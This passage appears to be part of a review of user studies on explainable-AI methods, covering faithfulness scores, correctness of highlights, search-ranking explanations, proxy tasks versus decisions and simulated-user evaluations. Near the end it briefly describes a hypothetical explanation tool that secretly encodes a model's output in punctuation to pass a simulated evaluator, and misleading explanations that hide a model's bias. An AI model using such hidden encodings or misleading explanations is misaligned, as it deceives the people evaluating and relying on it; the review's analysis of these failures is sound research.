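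Colin and colleagues then scored each method's faithfulness by deleting pixels from the image, starting with those the method rated most important. The scores had a weak and possibly negative relation to usefulness, and the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks were among the best on faithfulness. Six methods per task are too few to conclude that faithfulness makes explanations less useful, but a researcher could not have used this score to pick the most useful method.

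A plausible reason for the fox results is that a map can correctly show that the classifier uses the ears without showing whether it uses their shape, size or colour. The researchers found that explanations helped less when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes, as they did for the foxes.

### Setting the correctness in advance

Maps from methods such as GradCAM and occlusion differ in appearance as well as faithfulness, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by constructing the explanations themselves. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlight meant to mark the part of the line behind each decision. Each participant saw highlights that overlapped the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, with the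 level fixed throughout. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more.

Participants were less accurate when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. Accuracy didn't fall further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, and even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did much better than chance.

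This is the best evidence that correctness matters to readers, since only the correctness of the explanations was meant to vary. But the researchers knew the correct answer because they had built the AI. Measures such as sufficiency only estimate correctness, and the experiment didn't test how good those estimates are. The results also suggest that scoring slightly better on such a measure may make no difference to users, even if the measure is accurate.

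*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven computed measures, including the number of features changed, with 167 people's ratings of 85 explanations. Each explanation showed how an input would have to change to get a different output. The measures correlated only weakly with the ratings, and combining them didn't reliably help.

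However, the ratings varied little, so there was little variation to predict. One method produced all the explanations, and their average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale. Ratings are also a poor substitute for measuring performance. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's outputs better with explanations they rated highly, and Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct.

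### Rebuilding a search ranking

For search, Chowdhury and colleagues ran a user study of RankSHAP with 30 participants. Each participant saw ten sets of five passages, with a bar chart of the words that had raised or lowered passages in a ranking. Without seeing the query, they had to put the passages in the BERT-based ranker's order and guess the query. One query was about whether honey is a healthier substitute for sugar. GPT-4 scored how similar each guess was to the real query.

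| Method | Computed fidelity, top 10 | Agreement of people's order with the ranker's (tau) | Similarity of guessed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

All three columns rank the methods in the same order, the closest match between computed and human results in any of these studies. But the match is partly due to the study's design. Fidelity comes from sorting passages by the total importance of their words, and participants given the same chart and task probably did something similar by eye.

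The differences between neighbouring methods are also small. On the ordering task, RankSHAP's average tau was 0.56 and RankingSHAP's was 0.52. The 300 answers give about 60 per method. If tau varied as much between answers as it does for randomly shuffled lists of five, each average would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is more than the gap between the two methods. The paper gives RankSHAP's lead on this task as 19.1%, but 0.56 is only 8% higher than 0.52. The 19.1% figure roughly fits the query-guessing task.

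The study had no group without charts. Participants with random charts still did better than chance, probably because they read the passages and guessed what the query was about. Unlike Hase and Bansal, the researchers showed participants an explanation of the same ranking they had to rebuild. The results therefore show how well a chart conveys one known order, but not whether it would help an engineer predict how the ranker would treat other passages.

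Newer studies of search and recommendation have measured trust and perceptions instead. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants chose which of two AI-written answers they trusted more, before and after seeing explanations of the answers' quality. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) includes a study in which 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. These choices and ratings don't measure whether people can predict the system's behaviour.

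### From proxy tasks to decisions

Most users make decisions with a model's help, and predicting the model's output is a stand-in for that. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) call such prediction a proxy task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Proxy tasks still involve people, unlike functionally grounded evaluation.

The researchers compared the two situations using photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a plate's fat content as above a given percentage. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of ingredients the AI had recognised.

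| Result | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred it in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred it in the decision task | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy in the proxy task | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences reversed between the two tasks. The accuracy results conflict less, since the type of explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either task. But nothing in the proxy task's results suggested that showing similar plates would help people catch the AI's mistakes, and catching mistakes is a major reason to show explanations.

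Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation in a proxy task but can ignore it when making a decision. In a small follow-up that supports this, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task.

Even if a computed score predicted success on a proxy task, it would still need to be tested on people's decisions. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a test of decisions in which professional fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which explains tree-based models, did not improve the analysts' decisions compared with showing the model's score alone.

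### Simulated users

Studies with professionals are slow and expensive, so researchers can test only a few explanation methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose screening the methods first with a simulated user, which they call a SimEval:

1. Choose the question that users will have to answer, such as whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise the price a model predicts.
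2. Collect many cases with the information a user would see, including the explanation, and the correct answer to the question.
3. Train a program to answer the question from that information.
4. Test the program on new cases, and repeat the process for each explanation method.

If the program can't learn to answer the question, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. This is still functionally grounded evaluation because no people take part, but the score applies to a particular task.

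The researchers compared programs with people on three tasks and ran the human studies for the last two themselves, with 20 people per explanation. GAM is an additive model whose separate parts serve as the explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
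| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Detect badly filled-in missing data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

Where one explanation gave the program a large advantage, it usually helped people too. SHAP was useful for finding the data error but not for predicting what happens to the output when a feature rises. This fits the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a feature's positive importance doesn't guarantee that the output rises with it. No single ranking of LIME and SHAP could have predicted both results. Chen and Talwalkar report that a SimEval also agreed with the negative result for fraud analysts.

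On the first task, the match between the program and people is weaker than it looks. The human figures come from Hase and Bansal and average their forward and counterfactual tests on census records. In the forward test, the program was given explanations of the test inputs, but the students were not. LIME's display also included the surrogate's prediction, which nearly reveals the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave the program only the weights, its accuracy fell from 100% to 96%.

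People also have limits that the program lacks. In pilot studies, participants struggled with three or more features, so the furniture task used only length and height. Detailed instructions led many participants to assume that a positive importance for length meant a longer item would cost more. The program is not affected by such preconceptions, and it may do better with a complicated explanation that would overwhelm a person.

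A SimEval also cannot detect unfaithfulness. If a tool encoded the model's output in its choice of words, like the system that picks a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones, the program would soon learn to predict that output perfectly.

### Faithful but useless, helpful but unfaithful

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether attributions help people choose between models. They showed 796 people bar charts of feature importances for two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. Some participants saw random numbers instead. The table shows the share of correct choices.

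| Chart | 19 features | 27 features, many of them sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The ridge and lasso charts showed the models' coefficients, so the numbers were exact. With the larger set of features, people still chose better with random charts than with ridge charts. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random charts picked the model with the lower displayed error, which was the right choice in six of the ten comparisons. If so, accurate charts distracted people from the displayed error, which was a better clue. The number of features shown, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect.

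An unfaithful explanation can also lead people to trust a model they shouldn't. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. But information can improve decisions without explaining the model. Chen and Talwalkar describe a document-matching task in which highlights from standard explanation methods made people more confident but their choices worse. Highlights of similar passages in the two documents led to better choices, even though they described the documents and not the model.

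The same could happen in a study of search. The hypothetical tool that returns the words a passage shares with the query never runs the ranker, but its lists would greatly help participants guess the query.
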